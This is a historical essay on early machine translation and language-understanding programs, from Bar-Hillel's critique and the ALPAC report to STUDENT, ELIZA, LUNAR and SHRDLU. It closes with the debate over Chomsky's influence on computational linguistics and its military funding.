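If a word belongs to more than one category, the program must follow each possibility, and many of them succeed. "Time flies like an arrow" became the stock example. Even a small dictionary allows these analyses:

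| Meaning | time | flies | like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes as an arrow does | noun | verb | preposition |
| Insects called time flies are fond of an arrow | modifier | noun | verb |
| Measure the speed of flies as an arrow would | command | noun | preposition |
| Measure the speed of those flies that resemble an arrow | command | noun | preposition |

The last two readings use the same categories and differ only in whether "like an arrow" modifies the measuring or the flies. People rarely notice more than the first reading.

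Bar-Hillel had met the same problem with his cancelling symbols. "Paul thought that John slept soundly" starts with 36 possible combinations of symbols. He counted three readings, but his rules allow four, because "that" can either introduce a clause or modify "John", and "soundly" can modify either "slept" or "thought" in both cases. Since the inventor of the method missed a reading of a six-word sentence, nobody was likely to foresee every reading of a long one.

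A parser that finds all these trees is working correctly, since the grammar permits them. More rules would let it handle more sentences but would often add readings too. Oettinger concluded in 1963 that "the outlook is grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation.

### The box in the pen

By then Bar-Hillel had argued that a perfect parser would not be enough. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) criticized research groups in the United States and Britain for pursuing fully automatic, high-quality translation, which he considered an unreasonable aim. The version he published in 1960 reached many more readers. In an appendix, he claimed to demonstrate with a short story that the aim was unattainable. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

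"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Syntax doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both cases and the sentence has the same parse tree. Bar-Hillel argued that the surrounding text may not settle the meaning either, however much of it there is. Readers choose the playpen because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A machine would need this fact, countless others, and the conclusions that follow from them. It would therefore need "a universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical".

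Bar-Hillel's argument is convincing about grammar. The two meanings in his example share every grammatical property, so no improvement in the rules of syntax could separate them. But it does not follow that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose between them. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia by hand and that this was hopeless. He did not consider that a program might pick up much of the relevant information from large amounts of text, as statistical systems later did.

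His report also has a weakness as a survey. He visited most of the American groups in October 1958, when hardly any had been working at full scale for more than two years, but he did not quote a single translation they had produced. He had believed since 1951 that full automation was out of reach, and he recommended the partnership of machine and editor that the 1952 conference had favoured.

### Meaning first

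Margaret Masterman, a specialist in the logical analysis of language, founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit in England as an informal group in 1954. Richens, a member, had noticed as an editor of scientific abstracts that linguists who knew a language's grammar but not the subject made much worse translations than scientists who knew the subject but knew the grammar only vaguely. This is only one person's observation, but it suggests that grammar may not be the best starting point for translation.

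Masterman's group wanted to translate through an interlingua, an intermediate language that would represent meaning, and to organize it like a thesaurus. A thesaurus lists words under headings for ideas, and an ambiguous word appears under several. A program can therefore choose a word's meaning without parsing the sentence, by looking for a heading that the word shares with its neighbours. "Pen", for example, might be under both "writing" and "enclosure". The program would choose "writing" if the nearby words included "ink" and "paper", and "enclosure" if they included "sheep" and "fence".

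The Cambridge researchers believed that this method could solve Bar-Hillel's problem. In his story, "little John" and "toy" might point to a heading for children, and so to the meaning "playpen". But the method depends on the right words being nearby. Bar-Hillel had also mentioned "the inkstand was in the pen", where the shared heading would be the wrong one, because inkstands are associated with writing pens but cannot fit inside them. Masterman responded by inventing a context for the sentence, in which John's mother finds him covered with ink. More context may well help, but a list of shared headings doesn't show which things fit inside others.

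The group also took crude output more seriously than most. In work Masterman and Martin Kay published in 1960, the machine first produced a "pidgin" in the original word order, with a single equivalent for each word and made-up forms such as "(W)THAT" where English would require a choice. A second program was then to improve the result by consulting the thesaurus, and to repair the grammar by inserting articles and changing the word order.

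Bar-Hillel was scathing about the Cambridge group. He wrote that he could not persuade himself that he understood its idea of a thesaurus, so he would say nothing about it. The group had little evidence to offer him because it had no computer of its own in the 1950s and simulated much of its work on punched cards. The thesaurus was still a serious attempt at the problem that parsers left unsolved.

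At the RAND Corporation in California, researchers distrusted existing grammars and dictionaries and built their own from actual texts. They wrote rules for one text, tried them on another, corrected them and went on to the next. Bar-Hillel called this approach wasteful because grammarians had already drawn on far more text than RAND could collect. He was right about the 1950s, when researchers had to punch every text onto cards by hand.

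### What ALPAC found

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to advise American government agencies on whether to keep funding this research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. Its 1966 report dealt mainly with translation from Russian and with costs. The committee found more translators than work for them, and thought that all the Soviet literature in obvious demand was already being translated. It even worried about "a possible excess of translation".

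The committee concluded that no machine had yet translated general scientific text, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". The psychologist John Carroll, one of its members, had compared the output of three systems with three human translations. The machine translations were significantly less intelligible and less informative. Another study examined 200 pages from a system that IBM had built for the Air Force and counted 7,573 errors, about 38 per page. Omitted words made up 35 per cent of the errors, wrong words 26 per cent, wrong word order 13 per cent and incorrect choices 12 per cent.

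These figures are weak evidence of whether a better grammar would have helped. The IBM system relied mainly on its dictionary, and a parser might have supplied some of the omitted words, such as the articles that Russian lacks. The systems in use in the mid-1960s, from IBM and Georgetown, had the most rudimentary grammar, yet some of their users were satisfied even with unedited output. Most of the groups with more ambitious theories of syntax had not got beyond small experiments, and *The precursors and the pioneers* criticizes the committee for failing to evaluate them.

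It also finds two of the committee's comparisons unfair. ALPAC complained that the 1964 output looked worse than the 1954 demonstration's, but the later systems were translating texts that nobody had prepared for them. ALPAC also treated the need for an editor as a failure, although agencies routinely revise human translations too.

ALPAC recommended more support for aids to human translators, such as automatic dictionaries, and saw no prospect of machine translation useful enough to justify continued spending. American funding fell sharply. But the committee did not blame linguistics. It cited Yngve, who wrote in 1964 that the work had met a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand what they were translating. The committee took this as a reason to study language more deeply and asked the government to fund basic research in computational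 linguistics.

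## How did the claim shape programs that answered questions in English?

Bar-Hillel's story of the box in the pen was about everyday knowledge, and he thought no machine could hold enough of it. He had already criticized one plan for storing it, which John McCarthy presented in 1958 at a conference in Teddington, near London. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would keep its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do.

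The paper turned the Dartmouth proposal's speculation about words and rules into a design. McCarthy hoped that machines would learn abstract ideas from experience, but argued that they must first be able to learn them from a teacher. He knew how to express abstractions only in language, so he chose to program a system that "reasons verbally". Programmers instruct computers mainly with commands, which have to come in the right order, while people instruct each other mainly with statements, which a listener can combine with older knowledge. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it automatically draws a wide enough range of immediate conclusions from what it already knows and anything a user tells it.

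### The airport problem

In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts, such as that the car is at home and the airport is in the county, and with general rules. According to the rule about walking, if x is a walkable area, y and z are both in it, and I am at y, then I can walk from y to z. In McCarthy's notation, the conclusion is can(go(y, z, walking)). With "home" for x, "desk" for y and "car" for z, the conclusion is that I can walk to the car. The rest of the argument uses similar rules:

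1. From the desk, I can walk to the car.
2. After walking to the car, I am at the car.
3. From there I can drive to the airport, because home and the airport are both in the county and the county is drivable.
4. After driving to the airport, I am at the airport.
5. Walking to the car and then driving therefore gets me to the airport.
6. I want to be at the airport, so: walk to the car.

The last conclusion is a command, and the program obeys it.

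A machine with as much knowledge as a person would have to find these few premises among a huge number of others. McCarthy planned to file facts under the goals they serve. The program would look under "want to be at the airport", then under "want to be at x", then under "want x". He had not worked out the details. The Advice Taker was also partly a theory of the mind, because McCarthy conjectured that people's unconscious thinking consists of rules they simply obey, like these instructions for looking things up, and that their conscious thinking consists of rules they use as premises.

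In the discussion after the talk, Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". McCarthy's rules allowed the program to infer that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means "close to", this rule would make everything close to everything else. He also said that McCarthy had not explained how a machine would pick the right premises from millions of facts. He argued that the example's conclusion did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the example ignored the time of day. A sound argument, he said, would have to be more complex "by many orders of magnitude".

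McCarthy replied that he meant "at" only as the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it. He had offered the example as a way to think about reasoning, and he agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he thought that even this small example raised the conceptual difficulties, and that the complexity would be easy to add once they were solved.

He was right about where the difficulties arise. Suppose the machine learns that the car has a flat battery. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so the machine still concludes "I can drive to the airport" unless its rule about driving mentions batteries. The rule must also mention fuel, keys and blocked roads. McCarthy later named this need to list every exception the qualification problem, and in 1980 he proposed a kind of logic that assumes circumstances are normal unless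 there is evidence otherwise. That logic did not make large collections of facts easy to use, which was the part of McCarthy's reply that Bar-Hillel had most reason to doubt.

### Symbols of any kind

The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had shown at Dartmouth, also derived formulas by rules. To prove a formula B, it worked backwards, looking for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then trying to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. McCarthy noted that its formulas contained only the subject matter, while its tactics for finding proofs were built into the program. He wanted the Advice Taker to hold its tactics as sentences too, so that a user could improve them by making statements to it.

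In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. According to the hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organize a large enough system of this kind to act intelligently. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

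The hypothesis is broader than the medium claim, because the symbols need not be words or form anything like a sentence. They could stand for chess pieces, for example. Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as empirical, citing programs built this way that had solved problems in many areas and matched some records of people solving them. This evidence supports "sufficient" better than "necessary", since success with one kind of machine does not rule out others.

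### An algebra problem

The Advice Taker's user would have had to write formulas. *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) described STUDENT, an MIT program that produced formulas from English. Bobrow chose school algebra as its subject because equations are a ready-made formal language with standard methods of solution.

One of his problems is about a man called Tom who advertises for customers. If C stands for "the number of customers Tom gets" and A for "the number of advertisements he runs", it reads: if C is twice the square of 20 per cent of A, and A is 45, what is C? STUDENT solves it in five steps:

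1. It standardizes some phrases, so that "twice" becomes "2 times" and "square of" becomes "square".
2. It looks up each word in a dictionary and labels the ones that matter to its rules, such as "times", "square", "percent" and "of".
3. It splits the problem at certain patterns. "If", a comma and a question word mark off a statement from a question, and a comma followed by "and" separates two statements. Three short sentences remain: C is 2 times the square 20 percent of A; A is 45; what is C?
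4. It turns "is" into an equals sign, "20 percent" into 0.2, and "of" after a number into multiplication. The equations are C = 2 × (0.2 × A)² and A = 45.
5. It solves them. A fifth of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162.

The wording is ambiguous, since a reader could square the 20 per cent first and get 3.6 customers. STUDENT never produces this reading because it applies its operators in a fixed order.

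Bobrow borrowed Chomsky's term "kernel sentences" for the short sentences, but STUDENT uses very little grammar. It has no rules for noun phrases or verb phrases. It treats "the number of customers Tom gets" as one long name for an unknown and ignores the verb in it. It can also turn "Mary has 3 guppies" into "the number of guppies Mary has is 3" without any information about guppies or owning things.

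The shortcuts failed when the wording changed. Given "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears", STUDENT split off "4 pears" as a separate statement. It read the "times" in "the number of times I went to the movies" as multiplication. If a problem gave the same quantity two very different names, a person had to type in that the two names meant the same thing. Within these limits, STUDENT was quick. It solved a puzzle about two people's ages in less than a minute, while a graduate student needed more than five.

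Marvin Minsky, who supervised the thesis, described the program in 1968 as a model of "using meaning to solve linguistic problems" (quoted in O'Reilly's *STUDENT*). The praise is fair only if "meaning" refers to arithmetic. People wrote all of STUDENT's rules by hand, which fits the engineering claim, but the rules were not a grammar of English.

### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published ELIZA, an even simpler program that impressed people more. ELIZA searches the user's sentence for keywords, picks the most important one, and fits the sentence to a template. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template in which "you" and "me" surround some other words. A rule paired with the template puts those words into a reply, "What makes you think I hate you?" If ELIZA finds no keyword, it can return to an earlier remark or print a phrase such as "please go on".

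The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it.

ELIZA manipulates words by rules, but nobody who has read the rules would call this thinking, so the Dartmouth phrase cannot be a complete description of thought. McCarthy's rules of reasoning were supposed to lead from true sentences to other true sentences, whereas ELIZA's lead only to sentences that sound suitable. STUDENT's patterns are not much more sophisticated than ELIZA's, but its answer can be checked, because only 162 is correct.

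### Running a grammar backwards

Other researchers wanted to use Chomsky's grammar itself. A question-answering program could benefit from transformations, because "the man ate the food" and "the food was eaten by the man" should lead to the same answer. But as the translation researchers had found, such a grammar builds sentences, while the program has to analyse sentences it is given.

A program could generate sentences until one matched the input. Clues in the input would narrow the search. A question mark, for instance, shows that the question transformation must have applied. But Kuno (1965) judged that even a much improved version of this method was far from practical because it would have to generate an astronomical number of sentences.

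The alternative was to undo the transformations. Stanley Petrick worked out how to do this in an MIT thesis, *A recognition procedure for transformational grammars* (1965), and a group under Donald Walker at the MITRE Corporation independently developed a similar method. Petrick (1971) explained that the MITRE group sought a procedure for one particular grammar.

Undoing transformations is slow for several reasons. The program first needs a tree for the finished sentence, which may have many. It then has to guess which transformations produced that tree. Undoing the passive rightly turns "the food was eaten by the man" into "the man ate the food", but wrongly turns "the food was eaten by the river" into "the river ate the food". Some transformations also delete words, so to recover the source of "John swims faster than Bob", the program must work out that "swims" is missing. Each choice multiplies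 the possible histories of a single tree. Finally, the program has to run the grammar forwards to check that a proposed source yields the sentence.

Sparck Jones (1994) recalls in the historical review *Natural Language Processing* that researchers came to see transformational grammar as fundamentally unsuited to computation, especially to analysing sentences. That judgement was too sweeping, because Petrick later worked on a transformational question-answering system at IBM, which planners in White Plains, New York, tried on their land records in the late 1970s.

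### Questions about moon rocks

William Woods's 1970 paper *Transition Network Grammars for Natural Language Analysis* showed how to recover much of the same information without reversing anything. Woods started with the finite-state machine that Chomsky had rejected and made two additions.

The first lets a connection between two states carry the name of another network, such as the one for noun phrases. The machine pauses, runs that network, and resumes where it left off. For "did the red barn collapse?", the sentence network accepts "did" and calls the noun-phrase network. That network accepts "the", loops once for "red", accepts "barn" and returns control. The sentence network then accepts "collapse" and finishes. Because a network can call itself, the machine can handle nested phrases and has the same power as a phrase-structure grammar.

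The second addition gives each connection tests, and actions that store pieces of the sentence in labelled places called registers. When the machine reads "did" at the start, it records that the sentence is a question. It stores "the red barn" as the subject and "collapse" as the verb, so the result differs from the analysis of the matching statement only in the label "question". For the passive "the cat was chased by the dog", the machine can first store "the cat" as the subject, move it to the object register on reaching "chased", and then make "the dog" the subject. Woods called this an *augmented transition network*. He argued that it could do the work of a transformational parser in about the time a predictive analyser takes.

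His best-known use of it was LUNAR, a system for NASA that answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, gives its size as about 3,500 dictionary words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. The parser produced a tree, and a second set of rules turned the tree into a small program. A request for all samples containing silicon became:

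(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))

The computer tests the samples one by one for silicon and prints the names of those that contain it. In Woods's theory, which he called procedural semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the procedure for finding out whether it is true or for carrying it out.

At a demonstration in 1971, an early version of LUNAR answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical slips, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 per cent because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation. The people asking had not been told how to phrase their questions. But the figures exclude questions that involved comparisons or that the database did not cover. Geologists never used LUNAR in their regular work.

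The demonstration is good evidence that a hand-written grammar can be useful in a narrow field. It is a weak test of the medium claim, because LUNAR did little reasoning with sentences. If asked whether every sample contains silicon, LUNAR would check the samples. The Advice Taker might instead have deduced the answer from a general statement that every sample contains some of each element. Woods's notation allowed both methods, but LUNAR relied mainly on checking.

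Later projects tried to give other databases an English front end, which was much harder than it looked. Karen Sparck Jones described the problem in a 1994 address, *Natural language processing*. A town-planning database may list the owners of individual lots. Someone who asks "Who owns Market Street?" wants the owners of the lots on that street, and someone who asks who is developing the street should learn that the database has no such information. The grammar of these questions is simple, but to answer them a system needs a model of streets, lots and owners that goes well beyond the database, and its builders must make a new one for each subject.

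### Blocks on a table

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, completed at MIT in 1971, had a model of everything it could talk about. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a table. Hirst reports in *Computational Linguistics* that Winograd told it to "find a block which is taller than the one you are holding" and then "put it into the box". The arm was holding a red block at the time.

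- The clause procedure finds a verb at the start, treats the sentence as a command, and calls the noun-phrase procedure to analyse what follows "find".
- In "the one you are holding", "one" stands for "block" and "you" for the robot. A meaning procedure turns the phrase into a search for blocks in the robot's hand. "The" requires a single result, and the model of the scene supplies the red block.
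- A second search compares heights and finds a taller block, which is blue.
- "It" could refer to more than one object. The program chooses the taller block and prints a message to tell the user about this assumption.
- To put the blue block in the box, the arm must first grasp it, and for that the hand must be empty. The planning procedure therefore puts the red block down, picks up the blue one and moves it.

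The parser and the meaning procedures could also work together before the analysis of a sentence was complete. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can be parsed in two ways, because "on the block" may describe which pyramid is meant or where to put it. When the parser formed the phrase "the blue pyramid on the block", a meaning procedure checked whether the scene contained such a pyramid. If it didn't, the parser abandoned that parse and tried the other. The syntactic parsers of the early 1960s could not use meaning to choose between parses in this way.

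SHRDLU's method worked because the program had a complete description of a very small world, though Hirst writes that some people took it as a sign that full language understanding was near. If SHRDLU found no record of a pyramid on a block, there was none, but someone reading a newspaper cannot conclude that anything the paper leaves out is false. Winograd had also written the definitions for this one scene, so "pick up" could mean grasping a block with the arm, but not collecting a prescription or learning some Spanish. Each new sense would require another procedure and more facts for it to consult, and these would have to work with all the old ones. Bar-Hillel had made the same objection to McCarthy's airport example.

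### Meaning first

Ross Quillian thought a program should begin with meaning. In his 1966 thesis, he represented memory as a network in which each word's definition consists of links to other words. To compare "cry" and "comfort", his program followed links from both words until the searches met at "sad", because crying is making a sad sound and comforting is making someone less sad. His later program used grammar only as a check. For "lawyer's client", it first found in memory that clients employ professionals and that a lawyer is a professional, then tested whether a possessive could express that relation.

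In 1969 Quillian and Allan Collins found that people confirmed "a canary is a bird" faster than "a canary is an animal", as they would if the second required following an extra link in memory. But later experimenters found that people confirm "a bear is an animal" faster than "a bear is a mammal", although "mammal" should be fewer links away. As with the derivational theory of complexity, the number of steps did not reliably predict how long people took.

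Roger Schank, who worked at Stanford and then Yale, went further, writing that "we have never been convinced of the need for grammars at all". In his theory of *conceptual dependency*, a small set of basic acts, eventually eleven, represents the meanings of ordinary verbs. Schank drew his structures with arrows, but the same information for "John gave Mary a book" fits in a table:

| Part | Filled by |
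|---|---|
| actor | John |
| act | ATRANS (transfer of possession) |
| object | book |
| from | John |
| to | Mary |

Roger Schank represented "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John" with the same structure, built around ATRANS, the transfer of possession. The structure for "Mary took a book from John" differs only in its actor, so a program can use one ATRANS rule to infer from all three sentences that Mary now has the book and John does not. For longer stories, Schank and Robert Abelson added *scripts*, which list the usual events of a situation. If a story says that John ordered lobster in a restaurant, paid and left, a program with a restaurant script can infer that he ate it.

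Schank rejected grammar as a guide to the mind but kept a version of the medium claim. In his theory, people think in structured symbols, though not in the words of any language. His programs still needed some syntax, because only word order distinguishes "John hit Mary" from "Mary hit John". Schank's group put this information into expectations attached to individual words. On reading "hit", for example, a program would look for the actor before the word and the object after it.

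Hirst reports that by the early 1980s it was obvious that approaches with little or no syntax had failed. Most of the period's meaning-based programs had tiny vocabularies, and their makers tested them on a handful of examples, assuming that the programs could handle anything else if given more knowledge. Colleagues teased Schank's group for writing mainly about violence and eating in restaurants.

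### Winograd's change of mind

In the 1970s, Winograd and Bobrow worked on a computer language for representing knowledge, but Winograd gradually lost faith in the project. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores argued that programs like SHRDLU do not understand language and that adding more facts would not change this.

In their book, Winograd and Flores give the example of someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. Another person says yes, and explains when the first can't find it that the water is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true by a chemist's definition of water but useless to someone who is thirsty. Adding "drinkable" to the definition would help here but would be wrong if the person were worried about damp. They concluded that a word's meaning depends on the purposes and background that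 speakers share, and that nobody can write all of these down in advance.

This is a strong argument against SHRDLU's method, in which a programmer defines each word by a procedure, but a weaker one against computers in general. Today's language models can usually interpret "water" correctly when a thirsty person uses the word, although nobody has defined it for them.

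## How much did linguistics influence the people who built the programs?

At a July 2006 AI symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, Marvin Minsky said that Chomsky had blocked the development of computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, for forty years. Karen Sparck Jones reported the remark and disagreed with it in *Computational Linguistics: What About the Linguistics?* (2007).

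In interviews recorded in January 2011, Minsky said that support for research on meaning "virtually vanished from the planet earth" for perhaps 30 or 40 years because of Chomsky's influence (Minsky, 2011, *My opinion of Noam Chomsky's theories*). He added in Web of Stories' *Chomsky's theories of language were irrelevant* that linguistics departments in 1950 were full of people with theories of how words have meanings, and that by 1980 theories of sentence structure had replaced nearly all of them. He thought Chomsky's theories were elegant but irrelevant to the processes that take a sentence apart and connect its words with their meanings.

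Sparck Jones agreed with much of this. She wrote that mainstream linguistics is not about process, whereas computational linguistics is almost entirely about it. But she drew the opposite conclusion. Since the theories were of limited use, programmers went on without them, and the field had "learned how to fly by the early 1970s".

The programs of the period support her. Quillian, Woods, Winograd and Schank all worked on meaning between 1966 and 1975, and Winograd did so at MIT, where Chomsky taught. Minsky's account also overgeneralizes about theorists. Hirst describes how the logician Richard Montague and his successors developed formal theories of meaning in the same years. Programmers noticed these theories but found that the logic required too much computation. Minsky could still be right that linguistics departments would otherwise have produced something more useful to programmers,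 but it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

### What the programmers borrowed

Sparck Jones was not neutral either, since she had joined the field early through Masterman's group in Cambridge, which put meaning before grammar. Her list of the field's influences is still the most specific one available. In the 1950s, translation researchers took from Harris the idea of studying the contexts in which words occur, while others brought ideas from logic and philosophy. For most of the 1960s, computational linguists shared with Chomsky's followers a belief in "a formal apparatus that pairs word strings with grammatical structure descriptions". After that, she wrote, research grew without much input from mainstream linguistics and took more from philosophers such as Paul Grice, who studied how speakers convey more than their words literally mean.

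Sparck Jones allowed that everyone in the field was in one sense a Chomskyan, since they all believed in a surface layer, a deeper layer and formal rules connecting the two. But she thought this generalization was too weak to matter much, and it left out cognition. In *The AI vision then and now*, her statement for the 2006 symposium, she recalled that early language processing was meant to do what people do, though not necessarily in the same way (Sparck Jones, 2006). Nobody regarded the hard work of parsing for translation as a model of the mind. On her account, then, the programmers borrowed trees and rules from linguistics but did not need the claim that language structure is evidence of how minds work.

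The designs of the parsers are a useful check on such memories, because a program's grammar has to come from somewhere:

| Program or method | Source of its grammar |
|---|---|
| Petrick's parser | Chomsky's transformations, run backwards |
| Woods's transition networks | Finite-state machines, extended to recover the structures that transformations describe |
| Winograd's SHRDLU | The systemic grammar of the British linguist Michael Halliday |
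| Cocke, Kasami and Younger's parsing method | Phrase-structure rules |
| Schank's programs | No separate grammar, only expectations attached to words |

Chomsky's influence is plain in the first two rows. Hirst reports that researchers built parsers more powerful than phrase-structure grammars because they believed, following Chomsky, that such grammars were not enough for human languages. But the most famous program of the period used another linguist's theory, and Schank rejected grammar even though he had a doctorate in linguistics.

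The parsing method that Cocke, Kasami and Younger discovered independently is harder to classify. The time it takes to parse a sentence grows at most with the cube of the sentence's length. Its rules are of a type that Chomsky defined, but much of the work on efficient parsing in the 1960s was guided by research on programming languages, so someone could use Chomsky's mathematics without having any opinion about English.

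*Machine Translation* (1970), an unpublished plan from Stanford's AI project, proposes to express the content of sentences in a restricted formal language and then translate from it into English and French. The project's linguists were "betting" that something like Chomsky's deep structure, the underlying level of his grammar, would be adequate for this. McCarthy and other AI researchers preferred to start from mathematical logic. The group expected to explore both views, probably by making two translators. Unlike the interviews, the plan was written at the time, and in it support for Chomsky depends on people's training.

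Citations are less helpful. Communications of the ACM describes an analysis in which work on neural networks was prominent until the early 1960s but received far fewer citations than work on symbols in the 1970s and 1980s. This analysis covers symbolic AI as a whole, much of which had nothing to do with linguistics. Language was a minor topic in AI's early literature. Hirst counts only two papers about it in *Computers and Thought*, the standard collection of 1963. And a citation to Chomsky doesn't show whether a programmer used his grammar, rejected it, or only mentioned it in an introduction.

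### Chomsky's account of the distance

Margaret Boden, a British historian of cognitive science, described Chomsky's role as large and mostly harmful in her book *Mind as Machine*. Chomsky (2007) replied scathingly in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine* that she had confused the study of human language with formal language theory, the mathematics of grammars and strings. He called them "two quite different enterprises, with very little interaction".

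The difference depends on two senses of "generate". A grammar *weakly generates* a set of strings and *strongly generates* a set of structures. The two small grammars that divide "the dog chased the cat" in different places weakly generate the same four sentences but strongly generate different trees. According to Chomsky, nearly all of formal language theory is about strings, but only the structures matter for human language, because they are what the mind interprets.

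Boden had credited Chomsky with an insight behind modern parsers and compilers, the programs that turn programming languages into machine instructions. Chomsky corrected her description of it. He had shown that phrase-structure grammars of a certain form are equivalent to finite-state machines with an added memory that gives access only to the most recently stored item. This result is about structures, so he thought it might have some significance for linguistics, but he was much less sure about the other results. He also explained that *Syntactic Structures* (1957) opens with formal languages because it grew out of notes for MIT undergraduates, who already knew about models like Shannon's.

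Chomsky's reply is better evidence of what he meant than of how his readers used his ideas. He said very little about AI and mainly denied that he and his followers had ruled linguistics and shut out dissenters. He pointed out, for example, that his department had offered a permanent professorship to a prominent advocate of a rival theory, a grammar without transformations that Boden's colleague Gerald Gazdar had originated.

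In MIT's oral history *Noam Chomsky* (2009), Chomsky recalls his 1955 job interview with Jerome Wiesner, director of the Research Laboratory of Electronics. Wiesner suggested that he work on machine translation. Chomsky said the project made no sense, because only "brute force" would solve the problem and an understanding of language would not really help. Wiesner thought this a good answer and hired him for the project anyway. If Chomsky remembered the conversation correctly, he rejected the idea that understanding language would help build these programs before many of the engineers had adopted it. But he was speaking 54 years later, when systems trained on huge amounts of text had made the remark look prescient.

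### Who paid, and for what

Chomsky's 1956 paper acknowledges support from the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and Eastman Kodak. In the 2009 interview, he said that the three services had paid for all his work at the laboratory and that the Pentagon provided about 90 per cent of MIT's funding at the time.

Some of the sponsors had a specific use in mind. Knight (2018), in *When Chomsky Worked on Weapons Systems for the Pentagon*, quotes Air Force colonel Edmund Gaines, who said in 1971 that the service had sponsored linguistic research to build command systems "that could understand English queries directly". Much of this work took place at the MITRE Corporation, which MIT and the Air Force set up in 1958. As many as ten MIT linguists worked there, and Chomsky was a consultant. In 1965, Jay Keyser, a linguist serving in the Air Force, proposed replacing the artificial languages of military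 computers with a form of English based on Chomsky's ideas. One of his sample sentences was "The bomber the fighter attacked landed safely."

The linguists remember the work differently. Barbara Partee, then a student, told Knight that, according to the official justification, generals sheltering underground in a nuclear war would have computers with them, and it would probably be easier to teach the computers English than to teach the generals to program. She was not sure anybody believed this. Students could choose any topic connected in some way with getting machines to process English. Another student, Haj Ross, said he "never had any whiff of military work".

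Knight argues that Chomsky made his theories so abstract to keep the military from using them. In *Chomsky's response to Chris Knight's chapter in the new 'Responsibility of Intellectuals'* (2019), Chomsky answered that he had begun this kind of linguistics as an undergraduate in the 1940s, years before he had any thought of working at MIT. These dates are a strong objection to Knight's theory. Chomsky's colleagues on the translation project were writing a grammar of Hidatsa, a Native American language, and studying Turkish and Korean. Frederick Newmeyer, a historian of linguistics, concludes in openDemocracy's *Chomsky's linguistics and military funding* that Knight is right about the Pentagon's hopes but has no evidence for the supposed motive. openDemocracy's *The history of a science* calls Knight's explanation "utterly unprovable".

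The military money had at least one traceable effect on programming. An interviewee quoted by Chomsky recalls that the head of the MITRE project had to get the students to build a grammar and a parser together, to convince the generals that the students were worth hiring. Without a sponsor to satisfy, they might have kept to theory. Even so, Knight writes in SabrangIndia's *Why Chomsky felt ‘guilty most of the time’* that he and Newmeyer agree that no workable military application came of the work.

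### From translation to computational linguistics

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report that ended most American funding for machine translation, also tried to redirect the money. It accepts two grounds for public support: research in a challenging field broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or work with a clear promise of early practical benefit. Agencies had funded translation mostly for its practical benefits, so the committee judged it on those.

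Officials at the National Academy of Sciences feared that the report, read alone, might end support for computational linguistics too, so they asked the committee's chairman, John Pierce, to state what the field needed. Pierce compared its challenges with those of particle physics and observed that computers cost far less than accelerators. He proposed four or five centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each. He put the total at $2.5 to $3 million, excluding work on immediate applications, and preferred that the money come from the National Science Foundation. Linguists would use computers to state their grammars and theories of meaning in full detail and check them against data, whereas the translation projects had hired linguists to help make computers translate.

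The agencies cut funding more quickly than they granted it. Donald Walker, who had led the MITRE group, recalled that in the years that followed, the argument for basic research "seemed to frighten rather than challenge" the agencies (Walker, in *A Society in Transition*). Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded language processing at the time was full-scale machine translation, so the agencies had little else to continue funding. The translation researcher Winfred Lehmann remembered that the National Science Foundation paid no further attention to machine translation until 1985 (Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*).

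In 1968 the researchers' professional society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics. The researchers had founded it on 13 June 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, with Victor Yngve as president and David Hays of RAND as vice-president (*Professional Society Formed* (1962), in Mechanical Translation). It had about 100 members in its first year or two, according to the association's notes (ACL). It held its first annual meeting in Denver in August 1963, on the two days before the Association for Computing Machinery's national conference (Nerbonne (2002), in *Forty Years of ACL Meetings, 1963-2002*).

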